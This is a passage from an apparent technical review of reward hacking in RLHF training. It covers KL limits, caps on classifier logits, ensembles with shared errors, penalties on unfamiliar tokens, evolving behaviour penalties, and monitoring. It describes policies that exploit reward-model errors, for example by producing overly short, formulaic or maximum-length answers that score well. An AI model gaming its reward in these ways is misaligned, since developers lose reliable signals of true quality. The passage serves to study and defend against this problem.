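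With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points of reward with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats, so a KL penalty with any ordinary β would hardly discourage it. The proof shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find one.

A KL limit can fail even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But they give an example in which the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers and noisy for mediocre ones, so strong selection for high reward picks mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models and found that they appeared to have light tails, so they suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the decline Gao and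 colleagues saw. One model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama model, for example, were roughly normally distributed.

For a classifier, whether this failure is possible depends on the form of the reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so texts that make up 0.01% of the output can add at most 0.0001 to the average. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average of any reward between 0 and 1 to √(KL/2). This limit is 0.035 at 0.0024 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 1, the reward's full range, and so is no longer a constraint. The log-probability has no lower limit, but it can't rise above zero, so it can't produce extremely high rewards either.

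The logit has no upper limit, though calibration would keep its errors light-tailed. If a classifier is calibrated on the reference policy's text, a text with logit t has less than an e^(−t) chance of being bad, so bad texts with logits above t make up less than e^(−t) of the output. An off-the-shelf classifier may not be calibrated on generated text, especially at extreme scores, so a developer who uses the logit should consider capping it. The cap must apply to each text, since Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average reward doesn't help. Capping hides differences among the highest-scoring answers and does nothing about bad texts that score just below the cap.

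### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble combines several classifiers in the hope that they make different mistakes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common rules for combining the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two discourage answers on which the classifiers disagree, but they also penalise good answers that are unusual. All three rules require running several models on each answer.

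Averaging an ensemble of classifiers can't remove an error they all share. Suppose five classifiers each add 2 to the logit of any solution that ends with a confident summary. The average and the lowest score are then both 2 too high. The variance across the classifiers doesn't change, so a penalty based on it doesn't help either.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the intermediate case. If each of J classifiers has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average score has an error with variance

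σ²·[1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J].

If the classifiers' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five classifiers reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 0.505σ². When a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers using one classifier with normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the expected overestimate is 2.35σ. With five classifiers, the limit is 1.82σ at ρ = 0.5 and 1.05σ if their errors are uncorrelated.

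They also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the classifiers share. If every text's true quality were higher by some amount h, and every classifier's error on it were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same. The developer therefore needs some outside measure of quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much diversity matters. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. One task used entailment classifiers trained on a general dataset, much like Roit and colleagues' reward. Within each size and task, the 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But on the two tasks with preference data, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than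 half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and those whose members had different pretraining seeds did best, but even these did not prevent every kind of exploitation. Training for factuality produced summaries that were too short, and training for helpfulness produced formulaic answers, because all the members overrated such outputs. Toxicity classifiers trained on the same Jigsaw comments would probably also share errors, such as scoring text as too toxic when it contains identity words.

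### Penalties for unfamiliar text

A KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference policy, whose outputs may be very different from the texts the classifier was trained on. Dai and colleagues instead penalise tokens that would be unlikely in the reward model's training data.

The reward model keeps its original language-modelling layer alongside the layer that computes the reward. It is trained both to score answers and to predict the next token of the answers in the dataset. A token counts as unsupported if the model gives it a probability of 0.0001 or less. After an unsupported token, the method replaces the target of PPO's value network with −15, which is lower than any real value. The policy learns to avoid such tokens, while in theory the values of supported tokens stay the same.

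Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens identify unreliable scores. They collected answers from ordinary PPO training and paired each with the original model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a larger gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers were supported and on 58.1% when they were not. Two repeat runs gave 71.6% against 62.3%, and 74.8% against 59.0%.

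They then trained Alpaca-7B, an open chatbot, with proxy reward models of three sizes. They had trained each proxy on 30,000 comparisons labelled by the 8-billion-parameter gold model. The gold score kept rising with their method at all three sizes, while most of the alternatives overoptimised. Their method also remained effective at KL distances where runs with various KL penalties had begun to fail.

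In a separate test, GPT-4o compared the trained models with the original Alpaca-7B.

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| PPO with a penalty on unsupported tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The penalty on unsupported tokens probably explains much of the improvement, but this test had no run with only a KL penalty, which Dai and colleagues' published algorithm also includes. Answer length may matter too. Ordinary PPO's answers grew close to the maximum length, and the method may discourage this because a longer answer has more chances to contain an unsupported token.

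The method suits reward models trained on the kind of answer the developer wants. With a toxicity classifier trained on forum comments, it would push the policy toward writing like a forum commenter. It also can't correct a classifier's wrong scores on text similar to its training data, and it may miss repetitive output, because a language model often gives high probability to a phrase that has just been repeated.

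*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) targets specific behaviours instead. At intervals during training, a language model reads the policy's outputs and writes penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies these penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. The method requires extra model calls, and it can only penalise behaviours that the language model detects.

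### What to watch during training

The easiest signal to monitor is the distribution of the classifier's scores. A sudden jump in the average may mean that the policy has found a trigger, and a collapse in the spread within groups means that GRPO has little left to learn from. Logits above the highest seen in a large sample from the reference policy are also worth checking. But a steady rise is ambiguous because even an ideal policy would produce one, so the scores alone can't show whether quality is gradually falling as rewards rise.

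A second classifier trained on other data can reveal errors specific to the first. In earlier work described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a dataset, using one to provide the reward and the other to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think the gap may understate the problem, because both models were pretrained on the same data.

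The developer should also track how well the two classifiers agree on how to rank answers to the same prompt. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation runs, this agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty. Some decline may be harmless, because answers of similar quality are harder to rank consistently. The second classifier will miss any error it shares with the first, and its own errors can look like errors in the reward. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single measure of quality looks exactly like an error shared by all members of an ensemble. They recommend using two measures of quality that work differently, such as an answer key and a separate judge.

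Human labels can reveal errors that both classifiers share, as well as answers that have become vague or irrelevant, if the labeling instructions cover those qualities. But a small random sample can miss rare failures. If 1% of answers are seriously bad, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 250 has an 8% chance. The developer should therefore also label some of the highest-scoring answers and keep them separate from the random sample. Human labels also arrive late and may share the biases of the classifier's training labels.

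### Limiting drift compared with correcting the reward

Ackermann and colleagues tested both approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies with a fixed reward model and several values of β, then compared them with their own method, which retrains the reward model with importance weights. Tuning β improved ordinary PPO, but no setting matched their method, either in the best gold score or in the score reached at a given KL distance. The result is more convincing because they had not tuned β for their method, although they ran each setting only once.

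The full method did better in the comparison than only adjusting the penalty, but most of its gain came from measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy, not from importance weighting. That change lets the policy move further from its original state in each round. Resetting PPO's value network and optimiser without the other changes raised the win rate only from 59.6% to 60.0%.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the bad behaviours they had discovered, and found that their penalties still improved the results. This is probably because the retrained model had learned to recognise the old behaviours, but the policy could still develop new ones.
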